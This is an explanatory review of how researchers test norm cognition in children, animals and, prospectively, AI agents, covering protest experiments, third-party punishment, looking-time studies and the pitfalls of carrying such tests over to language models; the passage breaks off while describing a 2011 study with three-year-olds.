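# Tests of norm cognition in animals and infants, and their use on AI systems

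## What norm cognition is and why it is judged by behaviour

Norm cognition is the set of mental capacities an individual uses to learn, follow, apply and enforce norms. A norm is a standard by which behaviour in a group counts as appropriate or inappropriate, rather than just common or rare. Psychologists and philosophers have studied norm cognition mostly in humans, increasingly in other animals, and in the last few years in AI systems.

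At a bus stop on a wet day, everyone moves under the shelter when the rain starts and boards in order of arrival when the bus comes. An observer who recorded only these actions would see two patterns of the same kind. The difference between common and appropriate behaviour shows in how people react when someone breaks the pattern. A person who stays out in the rain gets a puzzled look at most, while a person who boards ahead of the line may be told off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) also uses the example of sheltering from rain to explain that weather alone can make everybody do the same thing, whereas people keep to a norm partly because of how others react to those who keep it or break it.

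Sheltering is a statistical regularity, a pattern in what individuals usually do that does not imply they should do it. The telling-off is a sanction, a response by others that leaves a norm-breaker worse off. Exclusion from the group and physical attack are also sanctions.

In real queues, people often let violations pass. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had people push into queues in New York and recorded what happened. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (2008), those waiting physically ejected the intruder on only 10% of occasions, and on about half the occasions nobody reacted at all, even with a dirty look. When two people pushed in together, the rate of objections rose to 91%. A norm can evidently persist even when many violations go unchallenged, so a single unchallenged violation is weak evidence that no norm exists.

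A rebuke does not prove a norm either, because anyone who loses a place in line has a private reason to be annoyed. Schmitt, Dubé and Leclerc (1992) addressed this problem in a field experiment at the ticket counter of Grand Central Station. When a stranger cut in, the person directly behind the intruder reacted in 37% of trials if nobody else was further back in line, and in 60% if two more people were. When the intruder instead acted as a friend of someone already in line, the figures fell to 10% and 13%. The person behind lost one place in every case, so the loss alone cannot explain the difference. The percentages are rough, since each is based on 30 trials.

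Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked fans of the rock group who were waiting overnight for good places at a concert to imagine people jumping the queue. According to the British Psychological Society, the fans said they would be just as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead. A queue-jumper behind them would not move them further back, but the researchers still suspected a practical motive for the outrage, because any threat to the queue might end in chaos for everyone in it.

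### Two kinds of expectation

The developmental psychologists Schmidt and Rakoczy, in *Developing an understanding of normativity*, distinguish expectations about what people will do from expectations about what they should do. If I expect you to shelter from the rain and you don't, my expectation was wrong and I revise it. But if I expect you to queue and you push in, I keep the expectation and find fault with you. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, because the mind has to match the world in the first case and the world has to match the mind in the second.

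An expectation of the second kind is an ought-thought, a mental state about what should be the case rather than what is or will be. "Ought" has a fairly narrow sense here, which excludes advice to oneself such as "I ought to take an umbrella" to stay dry. An animal might be sensitive to reasons of that sort without any grasp of rules or of what is permissible.

Schmidt and Rakoczy (2024), in *Normativity*, list four features of norms, and much of the experimental work tests for one or another of them. A norm sets a standard of correctness that goes beyond anyone's momentary preference. It binds people without compelling them, so a person can jump a queue and still be bound by the rule against it, whereas nobody can choose to disobey gravity. It is general, so it applies to anyone in the same circumstances, oneself included. And it usually holds only in some contexts. For example, hitting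 someone is acceptable in a boxing match but not elsewhere. An experimenter can test this last feature directly by moving the same action from a setting where the rule holds to one where it does not.

### Conforming, following and enforcing

A subject can do three things with respect to a norm, and evidence of one is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

A subject conforms to a norm if its behaviour fits the pattern, whatever the reason. Someone at a bus stop who stands at the end of the line because there is room there conforms to the norm of queueing without thinking about it. Fear of a scene would produce the same behaviour, and so would a general tendency to copy the majority, which needs no sanctions to sustain it.

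A subject may also follow the rule, standing at the end because that is where a newcomer should stand. The distinction goes back to Wittgenstein, who noted that a rule guides and explains the behaviour of someone acting on it, but not behaviour that only happens to agree with it. In ordinary circumstances, an observer cannot see the difference.

Enforcing means holding others to the rule. So many experiments look for it because it is the most visible of the three, but it is not simply a stronger form of following. Milgram's silent bystanders presumably followed the queueing rule without enforcing it, and people also enforce rules that they privately break.

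Researchers disagree about how much of this must go on in the mind before a group can have norms. The philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews define norms by what a community's members do to maintain a pattern of behaviour. They call these patterns "normative regularities", which may exist even if no member thinks about what anyone ought to do. Theories of what the individual mind needs also vary widely, from those that require self-reflection to those that require only a feeling that something is out of place.

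### Why researchers rely on behaviour

Researchers can ask adults and older children about norms. Interview studies in the tradition of the psychologist Elliot Turiel have found that even preschoolers judge hitting or stealing to be worse than a breach of convention, and wrong whatever an authority thinks of it. Schmidt and Rakoczy value this work, and cite Turiel's finding that children's judgments of hypothetical cases are consistent with their conduct in real ones. But infants and animals can't be interviewed, and they note that interviews mostly reveal what a child knows about the prevailing norms, rather than whether the child feels bound by them. For example, a child may be able to repeat "we don't push in" just from hearing it many times. They argue that a more convincing test is to let the child witness an actual violation that does the child no harm, and see whether the child steps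 in.

Judging by behaviour also has a drawback, because very different mechanisms can produce the same action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* treats this as one of the main difficulties in studying animal minds. Researchers respond by listing the other explanations for the behaviour, then building conditions in which those explanations predict a different result. The entry adopts Julian Reiss's view that support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives experiments have ruled out and how plausible those alternatives were.

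This can be slow, as in a case that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her NeurIPS 2025 keynote. In 2007 a team showed infants a puppet struggling up a hill, with one character pushing it up and another pushing it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, and the team concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scenes but never in the hindering ones. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, the infants preferred the hinderer, and when the climber bounced in both, the infants split evenly. The first team's lead author replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories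 found no significant preference for the helper.

A simpler explanation should not be accepted just because nobody has yet ruled it out. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss have argued that sceptics about animal minds also need to give reasons for preferring their hypothesis.

### The four main criteria

Studies of norm cognition that don't use interviews rely mainly on four kinds of behaviour. Each counts as evidence of norm cognition because it is supposed to rule out certain rival explanations.

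- Protest: the subject objects when a puppet or a peer does something wrong. Experimenters compare this with the same action in a setting where it is not a mistake, so that a mere dislike of the action, or surprise at seeing it, would show up equally in both.
- Third-party punishment: an individual who is neither the rule-breaker nor the one harmed imposes a sanction, in the strictest tests at a cost to itself. This is meant to exclude self-interest, since a victim who hits back may only be defending its own food or its own place.
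- Teaching: the subject shows or corrects a learner, so that the learner does things the group's way. If the subject had only a personal habit, it would have no reason to care how anyone else did it.
- Telling a rule from a habit: the subject responds in one way to a departure from what everybody must do and in another to a departure from what everybody merely happens to do. Surprise at the unusual would treat the two alike.

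The literature gives the most weight to third-party punishment. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that only third-party punishment can distinguish a response to a broken norm from a response to a thwarted preference. Others deny that it is necessary, because people punish on behalf of strangers less readily than the theory suggests and the practice varies between cultures. People's behaviour in New York queues gives some support to this second view.

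### How a language model is made and how an agent acts

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many connected units, that produces text. During pretraining, its developers feed it an enormous body of text, and it learns to predict how each passage continues. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developers do not write out the model's behaviour as instructions, so they never enter a rule about queueing. But the text comes largely from the internet, where people complain about queue-jumpers.

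Post-training then brings this general predictor closer to what the developer wants. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. The rewards may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal, a description of the situation and a set of tools, such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. The model writes the next step, the software carries it out and reports the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Researchers studying norms can place several agents in a shared environment where they trade, refuse to trade or take points from one another, and so observe their conduct as well as the opinions they would give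 in a chat.

### Using a criterion as a template

In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz propose that AI researchers test rival explanations, as researchers who study animals do. As a warning, they cite Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading questioners' faces to tell when to stop. The horse failed whenever he could not see the questioner's face or the questioner did not know the answer.

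Applied to norms, the proposal is to keep the logic of a test, use it on a new kind of subject, and check whether the rival explanations are still excluded. In a test of third-party punishment, for example, an AI agent might watch one player cheat another in a game and give up some of its own points to fine the cheat. The agent has lost nothing to the cheat, so revenge for a personal loss is excluded, as it would be for a monkey in the same position. However, human writing is full of bystanders who stand up to cheats, and the agent may be continuing a familiar kind of story, which is an explanation that doesn't arise for monkeys. Giving up points also may not be a sacrifice, because food matters to a monkey whatever the experimenter does, but it is an open question whether points in a game matter to a model in any comparable way.

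Language makes the difficulty worse. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that artificial agents, unlike most animals, can explain, persuade and apologise in human language, and that their training history, safety tuning and instructions may substantially change how they come across. Schmidt and Rakoczy's objection to interviews therefore applies more strongly to language models than to children, because pretraining on human text should produce fluent statements about right and wrong, whatever else it produces.

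A test can also miss an ability that the subject has. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden object until later work showed that the container used to move the reward was distracting them. Similarly, a model that post-training has made agreeable might not object to a violation even if it registered it, much as people in half of Milgram's queues said nothing when someone cut in.

Two questions apply to each of the four criteria. The first is whether the criterion carries over to AI systems, so that passing the test is still evidence against explanations based on preference, habit or self-interest. The second is whether training on human text has spoiled the criterion, because the model could have learned the passing behaviour from what people wrote without having the capacity the test was built to detect. This second possibility is the text confound. It can affect a criterion that otherwise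 carries over, but like any other rival explanation, it needs its own evidence.

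## Protest experiments with young children and animals

Most protest experiments with young children use a design called the protest paradigm, which comes from *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008). A child learns a simple game. A puppet then does something that is a mistake in one condition but not in the other, and the experimenters count the child's objections.

The researchers wanted better evidence than imitation. One-year-olds already copy what adults do with objects, but they may only be picking up a regularity.

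### The daxing experiments

Study 1 tested 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds from German daycare centres. One of the games, "daxing", used a Styrofoam board with a gutter at one end, a building block, and two pieces of wood that fitted together into a kind of bat. A player could get the block into the gutter by putting the bat together and pushing the block along the board, or by just lifting one end of the board and letting the block slide.

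In the mistake condition, the adult called pushing "daxing" and treated lifting as a mistake. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as things one could do and named neither. The child then had a turn, after which a puppet, Max, who had been away during the demonstration, came back and announced either "I'm gonna dax now!" or "I'm gonna show you something!" After either announcement, he lifted the board twice, for about 15 seconds each time. Every child did two tasks in each condition, so the researchers could compare each child's behaviour across the two.

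Rakoczy and colleagues sorted the objections into two classes. Normative protest used the vocabulary of rules, as in "No! It does not go like this!" Imperative protest was an order without that vocabulary, such as "Take the stick!" An order may express only what the child wants, so on its own it is weak evidence. Orders are stronger evidence if children give more of them when the action is a mistake than when it isn't.

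The three-year-olds produced more normative protest in the mistake condition than in the control condition (t = 3.32), but the two-year-olds did not (t = 1.14). A t value beyond about 2.07 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. When the researchers also counted orders, the difference between the conditions held for the two ages together. The younger children therefore objected more in the mistake condition, but mostly without the language of rules, which makes the evidence about them weaker.

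Some of the children who stayed silent were probably shy. Before the games, Max made three practical mistakes, such as forgetting a tool he needed, and the children who corrected them also tended to protest more in the games (r = .46).

A weakness of Study 1 is that its two conditions differed in what the adult had taught as well as in whether Max made a mistake. Children in the control condition never learned a rule and never heard an adult treat lifting the board as a slip.

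Study 2A removed this difference. The adult first built with blocks in the ordinary way with each of 24 new three-year-olds. Then the adult introduced a game in which one block, half red and half blue, served as a die. A player could put a block through the matching hole in a Styrofoam wall only when the die came up blue. After they had played for a while, Max appeared. He said either that he was going to "dax as well" or that he was not going to dax but would rather build. In both cases, he then started building.

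The two conditions differed only in what Max announced, so a child who merely preferred the new game to ordinary building would have had the same reason to object in both. Yet the children objected far more when Max had said he was joining the game, whether the researchers counted only normative protest (t = 4.73) or also included orders (t = 7.40). The children seem to have understood that a person can enter or leave the context where a norm applies just by saying so.

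In pilot tests, the game with the die proved too complex for two-year-olds, so Study 2B gave 24 children of that age a one-step version in which players took turns putting blocks through the holes. They too protested more when Max had said he would play (t = 2.63), but they used so little normative language that the researchers could analyse only the broader count of protests.

### Whom children correct, and whom they defend

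Someone who sees a game rule as one group's convention should be less inclined to hold outsiders to it. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello tested this with 64 three-year-olds in *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (2012). Each child joined a group called the Daxos, along with an adult and the puppet Max, and got the group's multicoloured bracelet. A second puppet, Henri, belonged to another group, the Fendis, and had a black bracelet and a French accent.

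Each child then watched one of the puppets in four incidents. Half of the children saw the puppet play games differently from how the adult had played them. The other half saw it destroy things the adult had made, for example by puncturing a balloon on which the adult had drawn a flower. When the puppet played games differently, children protested in an average of 1.81 of the four incidents if it was Max, but only 0.56 if it was Henri. When it destroyed things, the averages were 1.81 for Max and 1.75 for Henri.

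Dislike of Max can't explain why the children criticised him more. When the adult asked which puppet should get to play with a toy dolphin, 14 of the 16 children who had just watched Max break game rules still chose him.

Two details of the procedure might have produced the gap. The adult had introduced the games with "We do it like this!", which children could have taken to exclude Henri, and the accent could have suggested that Henri hadn't understood. The researchers dropped both in a follow-up with 32 children, but the gap remained (2.06 against 0.75).

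Norms also give people permission to do things. Someone who understands that an action is permitted should be ready to defend it against an unjustified objection. In *Young children understand and defend the entitlements of others*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2013) tested whether three-year-olds would do this. They used two puppets, an actor and a "judge" who told the actor off.

In the first experiment, with 20 children, an adult either allowed the actor to use a toy or forbade it. Either way, the judge then took the toy, saying that the actor was not allowed to play with it. In a parallel task, the judge scolded the actor for playing a game, whether the actor was playing it correctly or not. Over four trials, children contradicted the judge in explicitly normative words 1.25 times on average when the actor was in the right, and 0.25 times when it was in the wrong. Some also handed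 the toy back.

These children might just have been backing up the adult. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 52 children. The adult always gave the actor permission, but either the adult or the judge owned the toy or had invented the game. When the adult was the owner or inventor, 17 of 26 children challenged the judge at least once. When the judge was, and the adult had no right to give permission, only 7 of 26 did.

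### Children correcting other children

All of these experiments took place in Germany and used puppets as the wrongdoers. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues used real children as the wrongdoers and tested 376 five- to eight-year-olds in eight societies, three urban (in Argentina, Germany and India) and five rural (in Africa and South America).

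Half the children learned from a video to sort objects by shape, and half to sort the same objects by colour. The speaker in the video presented the rule as how one plays the game, rather than as a personal preference. One child then watched two others play in turn. The first player had learned the same rule as the observer, and the second had learned the other rule and so appeared to be breaking the observer's.

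Observers intervened about 3.5 times as often when the rules clashed (95% interval 2.3 to 5.4). Estimated intervention rose in all eight societies, though in Leipzig the margins of error for the two conditions overlapped. The researchers had expected the largest effects in the cities and the smallest, possibly none, among the Hai||om of Namibia, who until recently lived as hunter-gatherers. But when the rules clashed, the Hai||om children intervened most and the Leipzig children least. The clashing player always came second, so some of the increase may have occurred because children grew bolder during the session, but that would not explain why how children objected differed between societies.

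In the five rural communities, children who spoke up mostly gave orders, such as "Don't do it", while in the three cities they used orders and appeals to the rule about equally. If Kanngiesser and colleagues had counted only appeals to the rule as evidence, they would have underrated the rural children, including the group that intervened most. They avoided this by counting gestures and actions as well as words, and checking only whether these became more frequent when someone seemed to break the rule.

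### Authority, inability and broken announcements

In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) accept that the children notice something has gone wrong, but doubt that it has to be a broken norm. They suggest three other things the children may be reacting to.

One possible explanation for the protests is that children object to disobedience, because the puppet ignores how an adult has shown the game is played. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing study, they found that many children looked to the experimenter first and intervened only after the experimenter ignored them. These children may have been acting in place of an unresponsive adult rather than upholding a rule.

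The ownership experiment is evidence against this explanation, at least as a complete account. The adult gave the same permission in both conditions, but the children mostly declined to defend it when the adult did not own the toy. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, describe another result that this explanation doesn't fit well. Three-year-olds enforced an arbitrary game rule if they and all the puppets had agreed to it, but not if anyone had dissented, even when 90% had agreed. A child who only wanted to see a grown-up obeyed would have no obvious reason to care whether the vote was unanimous.

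Alternatively, the child may think the puppet can't do the action properly and want to help. "It doesn't go like this" could be the start of a lesson rather than a complaint. The warm-up tasks, in which Max bungles simple jobs, may encourage this view. Brandl and colleagues cite an experiment by Tunçgenç and colleagues with a puppet whose hands were tied. It tried the right action, failed twice, and then did the wrong one. Children offered it more help than in the standard version, but they also protested in normative terms at least as much. So researchers may not be able to tell from the words they code as normative protest whether a child is enforcing a rule or helping.

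Schmidt and colleagues had already considered the helping explanation in their experiment with Max and Henri. They argued that if children were simply keener to help members of their own group, they would also have corrected Max more than Henri when the puppet clearly needed help getting music out of a music box. The children corrected both equally. The researchers also pointed out that many of the children voiced clear disapproval, such as "That is not how it is done!" But Brandl and colleagues find this kind of sentence ambiguous, so the music box result is the better argument.

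The last alternative explanation is that children protest because Max says he will dax and then doesn't. By 16 months, infants look longer when an adult gives a familiar object the wrong name, so a three-year-old could well be bothered when someone doesn't do what he has just announced. This objection is strongest for Study 2A. The announcement makes that study's comparison clean, but it also means that Max contradicts himself in the mistake condition and not in the control.

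### The traffic-light experiment

Brandl and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch by itself by acting out a story with toy figures for 37 children aged three to five. In the story, a father explained the traffic lights to his children, and one of them then announced, "I am going to cross the road." Every participant saw three versions of what happened next. In one, the figure crossed on green. In another, it crossed on red, which broke a rule but matched the announcement. In the third, the light was green, but the figure turned round and crossed the yard instead, which broke no traffic rule but contradicted the announcement.

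When the figure crossed on green, no child protested aloud. When it crossed on red, five children (14%) said something, and only one of them used normative language. When it crossed the yard, 15 or 16 children spoke up (the paper's text and table differ by one), and six of them used normative language, such as "Wrong! You have to cross the street!"

To test whether children are just less willing to interrupt a story than a game, Brandl and colleagues acted out daxing with toy figures for another 32 children, keeping the original wording. Fifteen of them (47%) protested in normative terms, which the researchers judged very similar to the rate among three-year-olds in the original study. The story format therefore does not explain why children kept quiet about the red light.

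These results make it plausible that the mismatch adds to the protest in the daxing experiments, but they don't show how much. The toy version of daxing had no control condition, and the researchers ran no statistical test on the traffic-light figures. The two rules also differ in ways that might matter. Daxing was new and an adult had just emphasized how to play it, whereas most of these children have probably seen people cross on red without consequences. Nearly all of them answered questions about the traffic rule correctly, but hardly any spoke up when it was broken, so a child's silence wasn't good evidence that the child didn't know the rule.

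A mismatch cannot explain all of the earlier findings either. In the experiment with Max and Henri, the puppet said only "These things, I have them now" before it acted, so its action did not contradict any announcement. Brandl and colleagues themselves surveyed 11 papers that used the paradigm and found no mismatch in five of them, or in one of the two experiments in a sixth.

Only two of the 11 papers that Brandl and colleagues surveyed escaped all three objections. In one, Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) studied protest over the treatment of other people's property. In the other, a puppet tore up another puppet's drawing. Brandl and colleagues say their classification is rough, but it poses a problem for the protest paradigm. Arbitrary games are useful because only a rule can make an action in them wrong. In both of these studies, however, somebody loses something, so a child might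 object out of sympathy for the owner.

Brandl and colleagues also worry, and better controls would not settle this, that a child who cries "This is wrong!" may simply be annoyed that something unexpected happened and have learned to say these words when it does. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes believing that others will follow a rule from believing that others expect one to follow it, and on her definition only the second belief turns a convention into a social norm. Brandl and colleagues concede that this definition may demand too much of a small child.

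They propose looking for other behaviour that would support the same conclusion. For example, an experimenter could promise a child a sweet for a correct move in daxing, then withhold it after the child makes the move. A child who repeated the move to show that it was correct would be claiming to be in the right, and it is hard to see what else the demonstration could be for.

Schmidt and Rakoczy do not address this critique in their 2023 review. They still call spontaneous enforcement "a very good indicator of norm understanding", while granting that a lack of it is inconclusive. They also interpret the experiment with the tied hands differently, grouping it with other evidence that children excuse a wrongdoer who had no choice when the rule is moral, but give less weight to intentions when the rule is only a convention. Brandl and colleagues agree that an awareness of norms often seems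 the best explanation of what the children do, but deny that protest can establish this awareness without independent evidence.

### Animals that refuse unequal pay

Animals can refuse an offer, even though they can't say that it breaks a rule. Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported the best-known case in 2003, in which pairs of capuchin monkeys exchanged tokens with an experimenter for food. When one monkey received a grape for its token, a partner that received only cucumber sometimes refused it. They suggested that the refusals were due to inequity aversion, a dislike of receiving less than another individual for the same effort. Later studies reported similar refusals in chimpanzees.

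There are at least two other explanations, and neither requires the monkey to compare its reward with its partner's. A monkey that sees grapes may come to expect one, and refuse the cucumber because it falls short of that expectation. Or it may be disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given it something better and didn't. This second explanation, called social disappointment, still involves a reaction to how somebody has treated the monkey.

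According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, follow-up experiments separated these explanations and found no sign of inequity aversion in apes. They cite Engelmann and colleagues (2017) for the finding that social disappointment explains the refusals. Because the follow-ups tested apes, they alone do not settle why the capuchins refused, but they show that a refusal in this kind of task may have nothing to do with fairness.

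Bonobo screams are another possible case of protest. Victims scream differently after an unprovoked attack than after one they could have expected, for instance in a squabble over food. The difference may reflect a complaint about a broken norm, but Schmidt and Rakoczy prefer the simpler explanation that unprovoked attacks are rarer and so more surprising or upsetting.

Even if a monkey did refuse cucumber because its partner got a better reward, it would be protesting at its own treatment. In a study of property by Rossano and colleagues, two-year-olds and three-year-olds both protested often when somebody interfered with an object of their own. Only the three-year-olds protested more when the object belonged to a third party than when the person was handling his own. A test of only the children's own belongings would have shown little difference between the two ages. A comparable test for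 monkeys would check whether an onlooker objects when one animal gives another too small a reward or steals from it, although the onlooker has lost nothing.

Rakoczy and Schmidt, in *The Early Ontogeny of Social Norms*, concluded that no species other than humans shows signs of both following social norms and enforcing them impartially on others. *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans* also holds that apes show no signs of group-level norms. It notes that children object in impersonal terms, saying how "we" do it or how "it is done", and takes this as evidence that they mean more than their own wishes.

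An animal without language cannot provide that last piece of evidence, whatever it understands. An ape may also have other reasons for not intervening, such as the risk of being attacked, just as a child may stay quiet out of shyness. Failing to find impartial protest in animals is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in children, particularly where nobody has shown that the animals would object to anything in that setting.

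### What a protest test needs

For protest to count as evidence of norm cognition, an experiment should have these features:

- The same action is a mistake in one condition and acceptable in the other, and the subject has learned the same things beforehand in both.
- The subject loses nothing through the mistake.
- The wrongdoer makes no announcement that the action then contradicts. If one is unavoidable, a further condition should include a broken announcement without a broken rule.
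- The wrongdoer is visibly able to do the right thing. It also helps to include a plain practical failure, to see whether the subject treats it differently.
- The rule and the wishes of whoever introduced it can come apart, as they did when the adult gave away a toy that belonged to the judge.
- The measure is the difference between conditions, and does not depend on words such as "wrong" or "must". Some children rarely use them, animals never do, and in a language model they are open to the text confound.
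- The subject has shown that it is willing to object to something in the same setting. Without this, silence could mean shyness, fear or politeness as easily as ignorance of the norm.

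## Telling a rule from a habit

Infants and animals can't object in words, so researchers often measure how long they look at events to learn what they expect of others. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, the subject sees an event end in two different ways. If the subject looks reliably longer at one ending, the researchers infer that it expected the other.

Looking times have an advantage over protest because they depend much less on boldness and not at all on vocabulary. But subjects also look longer at rare events, and most wrongs are rare, so it is hard to use looking times to tell a rule from a habit.

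### Infants watching people share

In *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, Schmidt and Sommerville (2011) showed infants films in which one person shared food between two others. The food was four crackers in one film and ten ounces of milk in the other. A black screen hid how much each person received. A still picture then showed either an equal result, such as two crackers each, or an unequal one, such as three and one. The 47 infants looked at the unequal result for an average of 10.57 seconds and at the equal one for 8.07.

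When the researchers showed the same food without the people, the difference vanished (7.10 seconds for the unequal display and 7.44 for the equal one), which suggests that the infants didn't just like lopsided displays. They also couldn't have worked out from the server's movements that the portions would be equal. The movement towards the person who ended up with more in the unequal picture lasted 15% longer, so an infant who relied on it should, if anything, have found unequal portions less surprising.

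The same infants then took part in a sharing task. Each chose one of two toys, received the other as well, and heard a stranger ask for a toy. Of the 12 infants who gave away the toy they had chosen, 11 had looked longer at the unequal result. Of the 14 who gave away the other toy, only two had. Schmidt and Sommerville concluded that the generous infants had paid attention to fairness, and the selfish ones to physical aspects of the scene.

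This is a strong association for such a small group. A general preference for asymmetry would not explain it, but a difference in experience might. An infant whose family shares food evenly sees more equal portions than other infants do, and probably gets more practice in giving things away. Such an infant could be surprised by unequal portions without thinking them wrong.

Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012) tested whether infants always expect equal shares. According to *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, they found that 19-month-olds treat an equal division as unexpected when the recipients have not worked equally hard. The infants took effort into account, but they may still have been predicting who usually gets rewarded.

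Researchers disagree about when such expectations begin. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, tested 120 nine-month-olds and found that they expected an experimenter to give two puppets one cookie each, rather than both to one puppet. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* cites a 2016 study by Ziv and Sommerville that found no expectation of fairness at six or nine months. By ten months, according to the same paper, infants expect that unfair individuals "should not, or typically are not" approached by others. A test of this criterion has to separate "should not" from "typically are not", and looking times are consistent with both.

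### What a long look leaves open

Schmidt and Rakoczy argue that looking times alone cannot, even in principle, distinguish an expectation about what people do from one about what they ought to do. One infant may think that people share evenly, and another that they ought to. A three-to-one division conflicts with both thoughts, so both infants should look longer at it, and more precise timing would not tell them apart.

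The same problem affects findings about conventions. Around their first birthday, infants expect different people to call an object by the same name and use a tool in the same way, but not to have the same tastes. They already distinguish shared practices from individual preferences. However, Schmidt and Rakoczy point out that the infants may be generalizing about what everyone will do rather than what everyone should do.

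Infants may look longer for reasons other than surprise. In an experiment reported in *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents*, 15 infants saw an aggressor hit either a character who had shared fairly or one who had shared unfairly. They looked for 11.85 seconds when the victim was the unfair character and 6.39 seconds when it was the fair one. The researchers pointed out that infants would have shown the opposite pattern if they had expected the aggressor to hit the unfair character and looked longer when that expectation was violated. The infants may have expected something else, or they may have been more interested in seeing the unfair character hit. Because a long look can have such different causes, a result that researchers predicted in advance is much more convincing than one they explained afterwards.

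Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, tried to test for norms more directly by examining what 11-month-olds expect to happen to someone who acts differently from a group. In their cartoons, two characters did the same arbitrary thing, such as knocking two balls together. A third character then did either the same thing or something else, such as throwing the balls in the air. The first two then either welcomed the third or turned away angrily.

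The researchers paired each action with each response, which let them separate surprise at novelty from surprise at the group's judgment. Infants reacting only to novelty should have responded most when a new action met with a new, angry response. Infants who expected the group to approve of conformity and disapprove of deviation should have responded most when the group rejected a conformer or welcomed a deviant. Pupil dilation, a standard sign of surprise, matched the second prediction (p = 0.019), but looking times showed no such effect.

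This design deals with novelty better than the sharing studies do, because the surprising cases are unusual only in how they combine actions and emotions. It also bears directly on norms, since sanctions are part of what distinguishes a norm from a regularity. But the infants may only have been predicting the sanctions, just as someone with no opinion about a foreign custom can learn that breaking it makes people angry. Köster and Hepach acknowledge this reading, though they prefer to speak of an implicit understanding of norms. They note that the pupil responses measured whether the group's reaction was unexpected, and did not directly measure how the infants themselves evaluated the deviant.

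### Chimpanzees watching infanticide

Wild chimpanzees usually tolerate infants, and observers have reported bystanders screaming and taking risks to intervene when an adult attacks one. Rudolf von Rohr, van Schaik and colleagues (2015), in *Chimpanzees’ Bystander Reactions to Infanticide*, wanted to test bystanders who had nothing at stake, so they showed videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees to 17 adults and subadults at two Swiss zoos. Some clips showed severe attacks on infants, including killings. Others showed chimpanzees hunting a small monkey, fighting other adults, or cracking nuts. The first time they watched, the animals looked at the infanticide clips about four times as long as at any of the others.

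The researchers tested several simpler explanations:

- Concern for their own young: females with dependent infants looked no longer than the other animals did.
- Movement and noise: the hunting and fighting clips had more than twice as much hectic movement as the infanticide clips, and slightly more adult screaming, but held the animals' attention much less.
- Infant screams: these occurred only in the infanticide clips, but in the group where the researchers checked second by second, the animals looked only about 17% longer while an infant was screaming.
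- Novelty: both groups had known at least one killing of a newborn, whereas hunting was new to them and attracted no more attention than nut cracking.

The last control shows that the chimpanzees do not simply look longer at whatever they have never seen, but it does not show that they recognise a rule. They had spent years watching adults tolerate infants, and had probably formed no expectation about how chimpanzees treat monkeys. An attack on an infant would therefore surprise them more than a monkey hunt, even if they had no view about what is permitted.

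Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues had also predicted that the infanticide would agitate the chimpanzees more, but the animals scratched, yawned and paced no more than during the other clips. The exception was one female, who made 88% of the 583 recorded threats and threatened the screen most often during the infanticide clips. The researchers suggest that chimpanzees notice norm violations among strangers but are upset only by those in their own group. This would fit the reports from the wild, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and animals that merely found the scene interesting would also look without getting agitated. Schmidt and Rakoczy add that the clips differed in many ways, and that nobody knows which of the animals' earlier experiences affected their reactions.

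Chimpanzees may simply pay more attention to unpleasant scenes. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* provides some evidence against this, since chimpanzees in one experiment did not watch negative social interactions significantly longer than positive ones (p = 0.43). But their viewing times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate preference, and the result is weak evidence about scenes as extreme as a killing.

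### Rules from a single action

With children old enough to protest, researchers can vary the signs that an action follows a rule while keeping constant how often the child has seen it. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, did this with 64 three-year-olds. In each task, an adult performed an unfamiliar action once, such as using a suction cup to push a block along a board until it fell into a gutter. The adult never named the game or said how it should go. After the child's turn, a puppet named Max said "Now I have that" and got the same result differently, for instance by tilting the board.

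The researchers varied two things about the adult's behaviour. Half the children saw an adult who seemed to recognize the objects and acted confidently. The other half saw an adult who looked puzzled, played around with the objects and seemed to make up the action on the spot. In each half, the adult either showed the action to the child, making eye contact and using the child's name, or was a stranger who sat at another table and ignored the child.

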